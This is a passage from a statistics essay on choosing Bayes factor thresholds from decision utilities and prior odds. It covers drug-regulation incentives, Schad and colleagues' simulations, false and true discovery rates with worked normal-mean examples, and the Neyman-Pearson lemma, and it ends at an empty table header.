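For the most lucrative drugs, a company could break even or profit by testing something it knew to be useless. Bates and colleagues therefore advise regulators to set the significance level at about a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the revenue, which keeps the probability that an approval is false below 25%. They consider this limit acceptable because refusing an effective drug typically harms society more than approving an ineffective one. For estimates of those harms, they cite Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), the journal version of the study of pancreatic and prostate cancer. The best level varied so much between diseases in that study that a single limit of 25% is unlikely to suit them all. The model also omits lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make useless drugs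 less profitable.

These incentives matter more now that the FDA plans to require only one trial by default, as it announced in February 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). If one trial at the 2.5% level were enough, a company that spent $50 million testing a useless drug would break even on average if approval were worth $2 billion. The June draft guards against this by calling for confirmatory evidence as convincing as a second trial.

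Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, extend the model to a regulator that also cares about effective drugs that never reach patients, including those that companies decide not to test. They find a minimum significance level that the regulator should not go below, however it weighs the two errors. At this level, a company whose drug is only as good as existing treatments would just break even by testing it. A stricter level would prevent no false approvals, because companies would not submit inferior drugs anyway, and it would discourage companies from testing some good ones. The regulator's utilities determine only how far above this minimum to set the level. The result assumes that companies know exactly how effective their drugs are, which is unrealistic because the main purpose of a trial is to find out.

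For a cancer drug with revenue of $5 billion, the model from Hossain and colleagues puts the minimum level between 10% and 20%, while the rule from Bates and colleagues gives 0.25% for a $50 million trial. Much of the gap arises because Hossain and colleagues count the whole fixed cost of developing a cancer drug, typically about $650 million, rather than the cost of the trial alone. The narrower figure is the right one for a company deciding whether to test a drug it already has, because the company has spent much of the $650 million and cannot recover it, so only the remaining costs can deter it from running the trial.

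Regulators have private interests too. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article, argues that approving a bad drug hurts the FDA more than refusing a good one, because newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug, while patients who die for lack of a good one go unnoticed. The article does not measure these incentives. If it is right, the agency's R is higher than the R its patients would choose.

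### The case for deciding nothing

Utilities involve many interests and there are few measurements to base them on, so a researcher might prefer to report only the Bayes factor. Schad and colleagues accept much of this reasoning and call their own utilities arbitrary. They conclude that researchers who cannot construct useful utilities probably should not be making decisions.

In *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, Danielle Navarro (2023), a former academic psychologist, blames the misuse of p-values largely on courses that taught students a single right way to do things, and hopes that Bayesian methods will not go the same way. If a whole field agreed on a utility function, researchers could easily come to apply a standard R of 4 as mechanically as they now apply the 5% level.

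*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) objects from the opposite side, defending significance testing. It cites psychological evidence against expected utility theory to argue that maximising expected utility is not necessarily better, and it considers minimising the false positive rate more reasonable than assigning false positives a disutility. But that evidence concerns how people actually choose, which does not settle how they should choose. Never claiming a discovery would minimise false positives, so anyone willing to claim one is giving some weight to missed discoveries, whether or not they state it.

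The main reply to the charge that utilities are arbitrary is that conventional cut-offs are arbitrary too, and imply utilities without stating them. A Bayes factor threshold of 10 at even prior odds, for example, implies a ten-to-one utility ratio. Writing the utilities down at least lets other people dispute them and check how much a disputed number matters. The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling U_FD in both examples from Schad and colleagues, with the other three utilities unchanged.

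| Example | U_FD | R | Required probability of H1 | Threshold at prior odds of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher | −25 | 2 | 67% | 20 |
| Harsher | −50 | 3.67 | 79% | 37 |
| Harsher | −100 | 7 | 88% | 70 |
| Milder | −0.75 | 0.83 | 45% | 8.3 |
| Milder | −1.5 | 1.33 | 57% | 13.3 |
| Milder | −3 | 2.33 | 70% | 23.3 |

Doubling U_FD does not quite double the threshold, because a false discovery also forfeits the utility of correctly withholding the claim. In the harsher example, quadrupling U_FD from −25 to −100 raises the threshold by a factor of 3.5. Changing the prior odds from 1 to 1/10 raises it by a factor of 10. Two researchers who disagree about a claim may therefore differ more over how plausible it was before the data than over how bad an error would be.

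Misjudging a utility also does limited damage. Suppose a researcher uses −25 for a false discovery when the right figure is −50. The researcher will then declare a discovery at posterior odds between 2 and 3.67, where withholding has the higher expected utility. The mistake is worst at odds of 2, where declaring has an expected utility of −10 and withholding has −1.7, a difference of 8.3. The difference falls to zero as the odds approach 3.67. By comparison, declaring a discovery that is certainly false loses 55 relative to withholding.

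The objectors are right about papers on which nobody has to act immediately. Readers differ in their utilities and prior odds, and an announcement of a discovery does not give them the Bayes factor they need to apply their own. But an editor has to accept or reject the paper, a regulator has to approve or refuse the drug, and a laboratory has to decide whether to pay for a follow-up study. If the researcher does not decide, these people still have to, and they need utilities too. An author who claims a discovery can help them by reporting the Bayes factor, R and the prior odds. At even prior odds, a reader with an R of 7 could then see that a Bayes factor of 5 was enough for an author with an R of 3.67 but is not enough for the reader.

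## Finding the threshold by simulation

Schad and colleagues simulated 500 experiments in which they knew whether the effect was real, tried different thresholds on the results and kept the one with the highest average utility. With the harsher example utilities and even prior odds, they got a threshold of 7, whereas calculating it directly as R/O gives 3.67. The difference is most likely due to chance, because 500 experiments are too few to locate the best threshold.

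### The procedure

The simulated study is a small reaction-time experiment. Fifteen people each respond twice under two conditions, which makes 60 response times. Under H0, the condition makes no difference on average, and under H1 it does. Each unknown quantity has a prior, including the typical response time, the size of the effect and the amount by which people differ. The procedure then runs as follows:

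1. Draw a hypothesis, H0 or H1, according to its prior probability.
2. Draw a value for every parameter from its prior, and set the effect to zero if the hypothesis is H0.
3. Simulate a data set from those parameters.
4. Fit both models to the data and estimate the Bayes factor, as if the truth were unknown.
5. Apply a candidate threshold and record whether the result is a true discovery, a false discovery, a true rejection or a false rejection.
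6. Repeat for many data sets and average the utilities of the outcomes.
7. Try other thresholds and choose the one with the highest average.

The fourth step takes nearly all the computing time. Schad and colleagues estimated the Bayes factors by bridge sampling, a numerical method for approximating marginal likelihoods. They fitted two models to each of 500 data sets, and each of the 1,000 fits took four runs of 10,000 iterations. Once the Bayes factors are estimated, trying another threshold takes a fraction of a second. Schad and colleagues also used the simulations for simulation-based calibration (SBC), which checks whether the Bayes factors are accurate.

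The effects in this example are very large, which is why a study with only 60 responses can often detect them. The prior for the effect has a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale, with the two conditions coded as −1 and +1. An effect of one standard deviation therefore makes responses in one condition take e², or about 7.4, times as long as in the other. For a typical response time of 403 milliseconds, that means 148 milliseconds in one condition and 1,097 in the other.

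### The counts

The random draws produced 245 data sets under H0 and 255 under H1. Two of the H1 data sets are missing from the later counts, presumably because bridge sampling failed on them, which leaves 498. Schad and colleagues first compared two conventional rules. One chooses the more probable hypothesis, which means a threshold of 1 when the prior odds are even. The other requires a Bayes factor of at least 10.

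| Rule | False discoveries | True rejections | True discoveries | False rejections | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable hypothesis | 23 | 222 | 170 | 83 | 2.50 |
| Bayes factor of at least 10 | 0 | 245 | 121 | 132 | 3.56 |

The counts and the harsher utilities (−50, 5, 10 and −5, in the order of the columns) give both averages:

(23 × −50 + 222 × 5 + 170 × 10 + 83 × −5) / 498 = 1,245 / 498 = 2.50

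(0 × −50 + 245 × 5 + 121 × 10 + 132 × −5) / 498 = 1,775 / 498 = 3.56

Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 prevents 23 false discoveries, each with a utility 55 lower than withholding. It also loses 49 true discoveries, each with a utility 15 higher than a miss. Total utility therefore rises by 1,265 − 735 = 530, or 1.06 per data set. A researcher who always knew the truth would average 7.54 per data set, and one who never declared a discovery would average −0.08.

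Of all the thresholds that Schad and colleagues tried, 7 had the highest average utility. It produced no false discoveries, a false discovery rate (FDR) of 0, and it detected 52% of the real effects, which is the true discovery rate (TDR). That is 131 or 132 of the 253 data sets with an effect, and it gives an average utility of about 3.9. (At a threshold of 10 the TDR is 48%. The manuscript at one point gives it as 52%, which is the share of real effects that this threshold misses.)

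The same simulated data can be used to score rules that involve no Bayes factor. Schad and colleagues also ran a conventional significance test on each data set. At the 5% level, the result was significant in 3% of the data sets without an effect and 59% of those with one. With the same utilities, these rates give an average utility of about 3.6, as good as a Bayes factor threshold of 10.

All these figures come from the 2021 manuscript, which is more than 100 pages long. Schad and colleagues published a 24-page version in *Psychological Methods* in March 2022.

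### Why the simulation gave 7

At even prior odds, about five in six of the simulated data sets with a Bayes factor near 5 will contain a real effect. Declaring a discovery gains 15 in those cases and loses 55 in the rest:

average gain = 5/6 × 15 − 1/6 × 55 ≈ 3.3

At a Bayes factor of 5, declaring is the better choice, as the formula implies, with an expected gain of 3.33. But each data set contributes either +15 or −55, so the gain has a standard deviation of 26.1. For the average gain to reach two standard errors, the simulation would need (2 × 26.1 / 3.33)², or about 245, data sets with Bayes factors close to 5. Only about 60 had Bayes factors between 1 and 7.

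With so few data sets, a handful can determine the best threshold. As the threshold falls from a high value, the total utility rises by 15 each time it passes a data set with a real effect and drops by 55 each time it passes one without, which cancels almost four of the gains. The best threshold in a finite simulation is therefore always just above the Bayes factor of some data set that has no effect. In this simulation, one or two such data sets with Bayes factors just below 7 would be enough to explain the result.

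Some luck was also involved in having no false discoveries at a threshold of 7. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 7 added ten or eleven true discoveries. With Bayes factors in that range, there should be one data set without an effect for every seven to ten data sets with an effect, so we would expect between 1 and 1.6 false discoveries. The chance of seeing none is about one in four.

Schad and colleagues say their utility curve should become smooth with more than 500 simulations. Their two later simulations, of a reading-time study with the same utilities and prior odds, gave best thresholds of 5 and 4, but the correct threshold in all three cases is 3.67.

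The formula shows that the experimental design does not affect the best threshold if the Bayes factors are accurate and the priors are right. Schad and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a way to find the threshold best suited to a particular analysis, and suggest that it may even compensate for the limitations of a design.

### The flat top of the curve

A simple model shows what the curve would look like without the noise. Suppose that the study produces a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Under H0, the z-score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under H1, the mean is also 0, because the effect can go in either direction, but the standard deviation is 4. Dividing one density by the other gives the Bayes factor:

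BF10 = ¼ × exp(15z² / 32)

This model closely matches the simulated experiment. At thresholds of 1 and 10, it gives TDRs of 67% and 48%, the same as in the simulation. Its FDRs are 8.5% and 0.5%, compared with 9% and 0% in the simulation. With even prior odds and the harsher utilities, the average utility of a threshold is 7.5 × TDR − 27.5 × FDR.

| Threshold | FDR | TDR | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
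| 1 | 8.5% | 67% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 60% | 3.52 |
| 3.67 | 1.7% | 55% | 3.66 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 53% | 3.64 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 51% | 3.58 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 48% | 3.49 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 44% | 3.27 |

The best threshold is 3.67, but expected utility changes little near it. A researcher who uses 7 instead loses 0.09 in expected utility per study, and one who uses 10 loses 0.18. Few studies have Bayes factors between 3.67 and 7, and for those that do, the two actions have similar expected utilities. The simulated threshold therefore has a large error, but this lowers expected utility only slightly.

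Expected utility falls faster below the best threshold than above it. A threshold of 2, a little more than half the best value, lowers expected utility by 0.14, and a threshold of 1 lowers it by 1.01. With these utilities, a researcher who is unsure of the best threshold should prefer one that is slightly too high.

### An error bar for the threshold

Schad and colleagues report the threshold of 7 without a margin of error. The average utility of 3.56 for a threshold of 10 has a standard error of 0.25, nearly three times the true difference in average utility between thresholds of 3.67 and 7 in the z-score model. Comparing two rules on the same data sets removes some of the noise, since the rules agree about most of them. Even so, the advantage of 1.06 for a threshold of 10 over a threshold of 1 has a standard error of 0.57, so it is just under two standard errors from zero. Separating thresholds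 of 3.67 and 7 by two standard errors would take about 10,000 simulated data sets.

An error bar for the threshold itself is harder to obtain. One approach, the bootstrap, is to draw 498 data sets at random from the original 498, allowing repeats, find the best threshold, and repeat this many times. This takes little computation because it reuses the Bayes factors, but it is not fully reliable for finding the peak of such a jagged curve. It also can't produce a false discovery in a range where the original simulation had none. For instance, every resampled data set with a Bayes factor between 7 and 10 would contain a real effect, so lowering the threshold to 7 would appear to add only true discoveries. Repeating the whole simulation with new random numbers avoids both problems but requires another 1,000 model fits each time.

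Under a standard large-sample approximation for the z-score model, a threshold chosen using 498 data sets should fall within a factor of about 2.7 of the right one in 95% of simulations. That range is roughly 1.3 to 10, so a result of 7 is unremarkable.

More simulations narrow this range slowly. Near the best threshold, the true loss grows with the square of the distance from it, while the noise in the comparison grows only with the square root. The error therefore shrinks with the cube root of the number of data sets, so halving it takes eight times as many. With 4,000 data sets, the range would still be about 2.2 to 6.

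A more efficient method uses all the data sets instead of only those near the threshold. The researcher fits a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, to the proportion of data sets with a real effect at each Bayes factor. The best threshold is the Bayes factor at which the curve reaches R/(1 + R), here 79%, and the regression also gives the error bar. This method assumes that the curve has the right shape. The assumption is plausible because, when the Bayes factors are accurate, the odds of a real effect equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds, which determines the shape.

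Each simulated decision could instead be scored using the posterior probability of H1 given the data set, ignoring the known truth. Declaring would then have the higher expected utility whenever the Bayes factor was above 3.67, and withholding whenever it was below, so the simulation would return exactly 3.67 and only repeat the derivation of the formula. Comparing decisions with the known truth is worthwhile only when there is reason to doubt the Bayes factor or the priors behind it, or when the decision is more complicated than a single choice.

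### Errors in the Bayes factor and its prior

The formula applies to the true Bayes factor, but researchers with complex models can only estimate it. Suppose a software fault doubled every Bayes factor. The best threshold for the reported values would then be 7.33, and a large enough simulation would find this threshold because simulation compares the reported values with the truth. Such a fault could have produced the result of 7, but chance remains the better explanation because Schad and colleagues separately checked the accuracy of these Bayes factors and found no sign of bias.

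A prior that does not match reality has a similar effect. In the z-score model, suppose the researcher's prior allows for huge effects and implies a standard deviation of 20 under H1, while real effects produce a standard deviation of only 2. At a z-score of 2.3, the data really favour H1 by 3.67 to 1, so declaring a discovery is just worthwhile. But the reported Bayes factor is only 0.71, because the prior spreads its predictions over effects that never occur. The best threshold for the reported Bayes factor is therefore 0.71, and the researcher should sometimes declare a discovery even when the reported Bayes factor slightly favours H0.

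A simulation can reveal an unrealistic prior only if it draws the effects from a realistic distribution and analyses them with the researcher's prior. Schad and colleagues used the same priors for both steps, so their simulation could have detected an error in the computation but not an unrealistic prior.

### Thresholds and sample size

Witt (2019), in *Insights into Criteria for Statistical Significance from Signal Detection Analysis*, simulated studies that each compared two groups. In half the studies the groups had the same mean, and in the other half the means differed by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect in psychology. Witt analysed them with a default prior that spreads its probability over a wide range of effects, although every real effect was the same size. She simulated 100 sets of 20 studies at each of 30 sample sizes, from 32 to 2,000 people per group.

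Witt looked for the p-value and Bayes factor cut-offs that best separated real effects from absent ones. With 64 people per group, the lenient cut-offs (Bayes factors above 1 and p-values below 0.05 or 0.10) did better than the strict ones (Bayes factors above 3 or 10 and p-values below 0.005). With larger samples, the p-value cut-off of 0.005 did better than 0.10. A Bayes factor threshold of 3 also did better than a threshold of 1, but by a much smaller margin, and the threshold of 1 was best or nearly best at every sample size.

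That agrees with the formula. Witt treated the two kinds of error as equally bad, so R is 1, and half the studies had a real effect, so O is 1 as well. But the formula says that the best threshold should not change with sample size at all. It changed here because the prior did not match the effects. We can calculate how far the cut-offs should move if the aim is to minimise the total number of errors:

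| People per group | Best p-value cut-off | Bayes factor at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 220 |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Over a trillion |

These approximate figures change how Witt's conclusion should be read. The best Bayes factor threshold changes about as much as the best p-value cut-off, but the utility lost by keeping the same threshold changes less. With 2,000 people per group, a Bayes factor threshold of 1 produces false discoveries in about 1% of the studies without an effect and misses practically no real effects, so a better threshold would gain little. A p-value cut-off of 0.05 produces false discoveries in 5% of such studies, however large the sample.

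At any given sample size, the Bayes factor and the p-value were equally good at distinguishing real effects from absent ones, because in these tests both depend only on the sample size and the test statistic. Changing the threshold reduces either false positives or misses but increases the other. A researcher needs better data to reduce both, and larger samples did so in Witt's simulations.

Witt measured success by a distance instead of by average utility. She plotted the share of real effects found against the share of false alarms, and took each cut-off's distance from the corner where every decision is correct. The closest cut-off does not always have the highest utility when both errors are equally bad, although she describes it that way. Suppose one cut-off misses 25% of real effects and gives false alarms in 5% of the other studies, while a second has 16% of each error. The second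 is closer to the corner (0.23 against 0.25) but makes more errors overall (32 against 30 in 100 studies of each kind). This can happen because the distance depends partly on how balanced the two error rates are, while expected utility depends on how many errors of each kind occur and how bad each kind is.

### Decisions in several steps

The formula extends to a choice between claiming an effect, claiming its absence and making no claim, but it does not give the frequency of each outcome. Schad and colleagues estimated these frequencies from their simulation, using the conventional thresholds of 10 and 1/10. When there was no effect, 13% of the data sets supported H0 and 87% were inconclusive. When there was an effect, 48% supported H1 and 52% were inconclusive. No data set supported the wrong hypothesis, but a researcher planning this experiment should expect an inconclusive result in most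 cases.

*Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) criticises a single cut-off of 3 for leaving out the inconclusive outcome, and recommends deriving decision rules from utility functions instead. It adds that such a cut-off is best only if both errors are equally bad. For a cut-off of 3, this claim is true only when the prior odds are 1/3.

Simulation is hard to avoid when researchers can look at the data before deciding whether to collect more. Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Bayes factor design analysis*, found almost no literature on planning experiments around Bayes factors, and worked through three designs. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) deals with studies that stop as soon as the Bayes factor passes a threshold for either hypothesis. The researcher has to choose both thresholds, when to look at the data, and the maximum sample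 size.

An example from the same paper shows the danger of stopping too soon. In a simulation with a real effect, the Bayes factor favoured H0 by more than 3 to 1 after about 20 observations. After about 50 it favoured H1 instead, and soon by more than 10 to 1. A researcher who stopped at a threshold of 3 would have wrongly concluded that there was no effect.

The four utilities alone don't determine when to stop, because the value of continuing also depends on future data and on the utility lost in collecting them. If each extra participant reduces utility by 0.05, for example, recruiting 50 more is worthwhile only if they improve the final decision by more than 2.5 on average. A researcher can estimate whether continuing is worthwhile by simulating whole studies under different stopping rules and subtracting the loss from recruiting participants from the utility of each outcome. Once data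 collection has ended, that loss is the same whatever the researcher announces, so the threshold for declaring a discovery is again R/O.

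## The false and true discovery rates at a given threshold

The threshold R/O determines when a researcher declares a discovery. How often those declarations will be wrong, and how often real effects will be missed, depends on the study as well as the threshold.

### The two rates and expected utility

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the probability of declaring a discovery when H0 is true. The true discovery rate (TDR) is the probability of declaring one when H1 is true. For a threshold k:

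FDR = P(BF10 ≥ k | H0)

TDR = P(BF10 ≥ k | H1)

Each rate takes the truth of one hypothesis for granted, so neither depends on the prior odds. The probability of a true rejection is 1 − FDR and that of a false rejection is 1 − TDR, so the two rates cover all four outcomes. Weighting the utilities by these probabilities gives the expected utility of a threshold:

P(H1) × [TDR × U_TD + (1 − TDR) × U_FR] + P(H0) × [FDR × U_FD + (1 − FDR) × U_TR]

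With the harsher example utilities and even prior odds, this reduces to the formula for the z-score model, 7.5 × TDR − 27.5 × FDR.

Betancourt splits the possible explanations of the data into an absence model, in which the effect is zero, and a presence model, in which it is not. He estimates the FDR by simulating data from the absence model and counting how often the analysis selects the presence model. His table of outcomes and his formula for expected loss do not fit this definition, because they have FDR where 1 − FDR belongs and the reverse. The formula also leaves out the prior probabilities. If L1 is the loss from a false discovery and L2 the loss from a true one (usually negative), the expected loss from declaring discoveries is:

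P(H0) × FDR × L1 + P(H1) × TDR × L2

If the researcher can also make no claim, there are three possible outcomes under each hypothesis. Their probabilities add up to one, so a full description takes four rates (two per hypothesis) instead of two.

Counting false discoveries in simulated data is a poor way to estimate low error rates. Schad and colleagues found none in 245 simulated data sets without an effect, but an actual false discovery rate as high as 1.2% would produce that result one time in twenty. Particle physicists work with error rates of around one in ten million, and Betancourt warns that simulation converges too slowly to estimate these. A physicist would have to simulate 100 million data sets to expect ten false discoveries at that rate.

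### Two meanings of one name

Schad and colleagues and Betancourt use FDR to mean how often a discovery is claimed when there is nothing to find, which other authors call the Type I error rate, the false positive rate or the false alarm rate. Their TDR corresponds to statistical power. Most statisticians use "false discovery rate" as Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) defined it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, for the expected proportion of errors among the rejected null hypotheses, counted as zero when there are no rejections. Benjamini and Hochberg took the term from a 1989 paper by Sorić, who called a rejected hypothesis a "statistical discovery".

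Suppose that 500 studies look for effects that exist and 500 for effects that do not, with an FDR of 1.9% and a TDR of 48%. The researchers will make about 240 true claims and 9.5 false ones. About 3.8% of the claims are then false, which is the false discovery rate as Benjamini and Hochberg define it. That rate would be higher if fewer of the effects existed, whereas the FDR used here would stay at 1.9%.

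### A normal mean, worked exactly

For simple problems, we can calculate both rates without simulation. Suppose a researcher takes n measurements with a known standard deviation σ. H0 fixes their mean at zero. Under H1, the mean has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor then depends on the data only through the z-score, here the sample mean divided by σ/√n. It depends on the design only through g, the sample size times the prior variance, divided by the variance of the data:

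g = nτ² / σ²

The z-score model of the reaction-time experiment is the case where g is 15. In general, the z-score has a variance of 1 under H0 and 1 + g under H1, where the true mean varies too, so the Bayes factor is:

BF10 = exp[½ z² g / (1 + g)] / √(1 + g)

*Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (Pawel and Held, 2024) gives a more general version, inverted so that large values favour H0.

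The Bayes factor grows with z², so a threshold for the Bayes factor amounts to a cut-off, c, for the size of the z-score. Setting BF10 equal to k, taking logarithms and solving for z² gives:

c² = (1 + g)/g × [2 ln k + ln(1 + g)]

The researcher declares a discovery when |z| is at least c. (If k is below 1/√(1 + g), even a z-score of zero passes.) Under H1, dividing the z-score by √(1 + g) gives it a standard normal distribution. With Φ for the standard normal cumulative probability, the rates are:

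FDR = 2 × [1 − Φ(c)]

TDR = 2 × [1 − Φ(c / √(1 + g))]

With a threshold of 3.67 and a g of 10, c² is 1.1 × (2.60 + 2.40) = 5.50, so c is 2.34. The FDR is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least that far from zero, which is 1.9%. Under H1, the z-score has a standard deviation of √11, or 3.32, so the same cut-off is 0.71 standard deviations from zero and the TDR is 48%.

The table holds the threshold at 3.67 and varies the sample size. It assumes τ is half of σ, so g is n/4. The last two columns compare this threshold with an ordinary test at the 5% level, using the harsher utilities and even prior odds.

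| Measurements | g | Cut-off for the z-score | FDR | TDR | Expected utility | Expected utility, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.57 | 1.0% | 7% | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.34 | 1.9% | 48% | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| 400 | 100 | 2.70 | 0.7% | 79% | 5.72 | 4.97 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 3.08 | 0.2% | 92% | 6.86 | 5.75 |

The best threshold is the same in every row, but the rates differ greatly. With four measurements, the researcher will miss 93% of real effects. The 5% test finds more of them, but its false discoveries outweigh the gain. A researcher with these utilities would do better never to declare a discovery, which gives an expected utility of 0, than to use the 5% test.

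The FDR first rises with the sample size and then falls, peaking at 2.2% when g is about 4.3. In a tiny study, the two hypotheses predict nearly the same data, so only an extreme z-score can favour H1 by 3.67 to 1. In a huge study, H1 spreads its predictions over z-scores in the dozens, so a z-score of 2.5 is more probable under H0. Because H0 fixes the mean at a single value, the FDR is also the significance level of an ordinary z-test with the same cut-off, and this level changes with the design.

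A looser limit on the FDR holds for any design. Every data set that passes the threshold is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0, so the TDR is at least k times the FDR. The FDR therefore can't exceed 1/k, or 27% for a threshold of 3.67. In this example the rate is much lower, because most of the data sets that pass have Bayes factors well above the threshold.

### An average over effects of different sizes

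The TDR of 48% for 40 measurements is the chance of a discovery averaged over the prior for the true mean. That chance is 4% if the true mean is 0.1σ, 22% if it is 0.25σ, 79% if it is 0.5σ and almost 100% if it is σ.

Betancourt explains why some such average is hard to avoid. When H1 allows a range of effects, a test has a different power for each of them. The lowest power is uninformative, even as a cautious summary, because power falls towards the FDR as the effect approaches zero. Averaging over the prior gives a single figure, but its usefulness depends on how good the prior is.

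The smallest effects also increase the sample size needed for a high TDR. Pawel and Held calculate the sample sizes needed to pass a Bayes factor threshold of 10. In the normal example, a TDR of 80% requires a g of 150, 90% requires 708 and 95% requires 3,226. If τ is half of σ, these values of g correspond to 600, about 2,800 and about 12,900 measurements. If H1 instead specifies a single effect, a difference of one standard deviation between two groups, 20 people per group are enough for a TDR of 80% and 38 for 95%.

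Pawel and Held also conclude that no sample size gives a power of 50% at a threshold of 1, but this conclusion results from an approximation in their sample-size formula. The exact formula gives a power of 50% when g is about 3.1.

One of their examples is a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia. The investigators planned for a drop of six points on an agitation scale, with a standard deviation of 15, which required 99 patients per group before allowing for dropouts. If H1 is a drop of exactly six points, a Bayes factor threshold of 3.67 has an FDR of 3.1% and a TDR of 83%. These figures look much better than those for 40 measurements of a normal mean, but the TDR assumes that the drug works exactly as well as the investigators hoped. If the true drop were three points, the chance of a discovery would be 32%, and no sample size could raise it above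 one half, because three points is midway between the two hypotheses. The trial found a drop of 1.74 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 7.17 to a rise of 3.69. The Bayes factor is about 0.37, which favours no effect by 2.7 to 1.

### Trading one rate against the other

With the sample size fixed, a lower threshold raises both rates. The next table again uses the normal mean example with 40 measurements and g = 10, along with the harsher utilities and even prior odds.

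| Threshold | Cut-off for the z-score | FDR | TDR | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 10.4% | 62% | 1.81 |
| 3.67 | 2.34 | 1.9% | 48% | 3.07 |
| 7 | 2.63 | 0.9% | 43% | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 0.6% | 40% | 2.87 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 3.67 adds 5.2 percentage points to the TDR and 1.05 to the FDR, or about 4.9 points of TDR for each point of FDR. Lowering it further, from 3.67 to 1, adds only 1.7 points of TDR for each point of FDR. At a threshold of k, the marginal gain is exactly k points of TDR for each point of FDR, because the data sets that only just pass are k times as probable under H1 as under H0. With these utilities and even prior odds, one more point of FDR loses as much utility as 3.67 more points of TDR gain, so expected utility is highest at a threshold of 3.67.

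The threshold matters less here than the size of the study. Using a threshold of 10 instead of 3.67 reduces expected utility by 0.20. Taking 400 measurements instead of 40 raises it by 2.65, before subtracting the effort of collecting them.

### Why no other rule does better

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when two hypotheses each specify the distribution of the data completely, a threshold on the likelihood ratio has the greatest power of all tests with the same false positive rate. In that case, no other way of analysing the data can find more real effects without adding false discoveries.

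The Neyman-Pearson lemma does not cover hypotheses with unknown parameters, because the best test usually depends on their values. Fowlie (2021) points out in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* that averaging over a prior removes this difficulty. Each hypothesis then has a single predictive distribution for the data, and the likelihood ratio of the two distributions is the Bayes factor. Therefore, for a given expected FDR, no rule has a higher expected TDR than a Bayes factor threshold, where "expected" means averaged over the priors for the parameters.

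A Bayes factor threshold of k has at least as high a TDR as any other rule with the same FDR. The two rules differ only on data sets that lead to a discovery under one rule but not the other. Those that lead to a discovery only under the threshold rule are, as a group, as probable under H0 as those that do so only under the other rule, because the FDRs are equal. Under H1, the first group is at least k times as probable as under H0, since its Bayes factors are at least k, while the second group is less than k times as probable. The first group is therefore at least as probable under H1 as the second, so the threshold rule's TDR is at least as high.

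The TDR is an average over the prior, so a rule with a lower TDR can still detect some effects more often. Suppose that a researcher with 40 measurements declares a discovery only when the z-score exceeds 2.07, which keeps the FDR at 1.9%. If the true mean is 0.5σ, this rule detects the effect 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the Bayes factor threshold. But it almost never detects an effect of −0.5σ, and because the prior treats both directions as equally likely, its TDR is 27%, compared with 48% for the Bayes factor threshold. Fowlie suggests that a frequentist can read the prior as a weight function that shows which effects they most want the power to detect. A researcher who cares only about positive effects should use a prior that covers only those.

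If H0 fixes every parameter, the expected FDR is the ordinary false positive rate, and a frequentist can accept it without believing in priors. If H0 has unknown parameters, such as a background noise level, the expected FDR is an average over their values, and the rate at some values may be much higher. Fowlie's alternative is to limit the highest rate, which means calculating the Bayes factor with H0 fixed at the worst value.

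The lemma does not determine which threshold to use. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid recalls teaching it as an example of the equivalence that Robert and Rousseau describe between the best policy and the best decision for each data set. He accepts that the likelihood ratio test is the only sensible kind, but calls fixing the false positive rate in advance "a pretty stupid way of deciding which one". Fowlie mentions the alternative of minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, which is what maximising expected utility does. The weights are P(H0) × (U_TR − U_FD) for false discoveries and P(H1) × (U_TD − U_FR) for missed effects, and dividing the first weight by the second gives R/O.

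### How often a threshold picks the right model

Astronomers often call a Bayes factor decisive when its natural logarithm reaches 5, which means odds of 148 to 1. *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy* (Jenkins and Peacock, 2011) calculates the error rates for this threshold in the same normal-mean problem. When g is 8, the threshold gives a false alarm in 2 of 10,000 cases without an effect, but it detects a real effect only about one time in five.

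They call this excessively conservative and argue that setting a threshold the data will hardly ever reach makes no sense. Whether the threshold is too high depends on the utilities. At even prior odds, it suits a researcher with an R of 148, who would lose on average by declaring a discovery at 20 to 1. If the study can seldom reach the threshold, the researcher should collect more data or not run the study.

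Jenkins and Peacock's most extreme case uses a single measurement with a standard deviation of 1 to choose between a mean of 0 and a mean of 1 (H1). The measurement must be at least 5.5 to pass the threshold. That is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean even under H1, so they sensibly suggest looking for a third hypothesis.

Jenkins later asked the same question about the simulated spectral line whose Bayes factors ranged from "bare mention" to "decisive". Requiring a decisive Bayes factor (here, above 100) kept false alarms very rare but identified the correct line shape less than 40% of the time. Jenkins cites a wartime result by Alan Turing that explains the wide range of Bayes factors. If the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the true hypothesis has a normal distribution, its variance must be twice its mean.

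In the simulation, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor had a mean of about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1. Turing's result then gives a standard deviation of 2.6, so about a third of all repetitions should give a Bayes factor below 2.3 or above 460. The result also gives approximate false and true discovery rates for any threshold. The table lists these rates for the harsher utilities and even prior odds.

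| Threshold | FDR | TDR | Correct decisions | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
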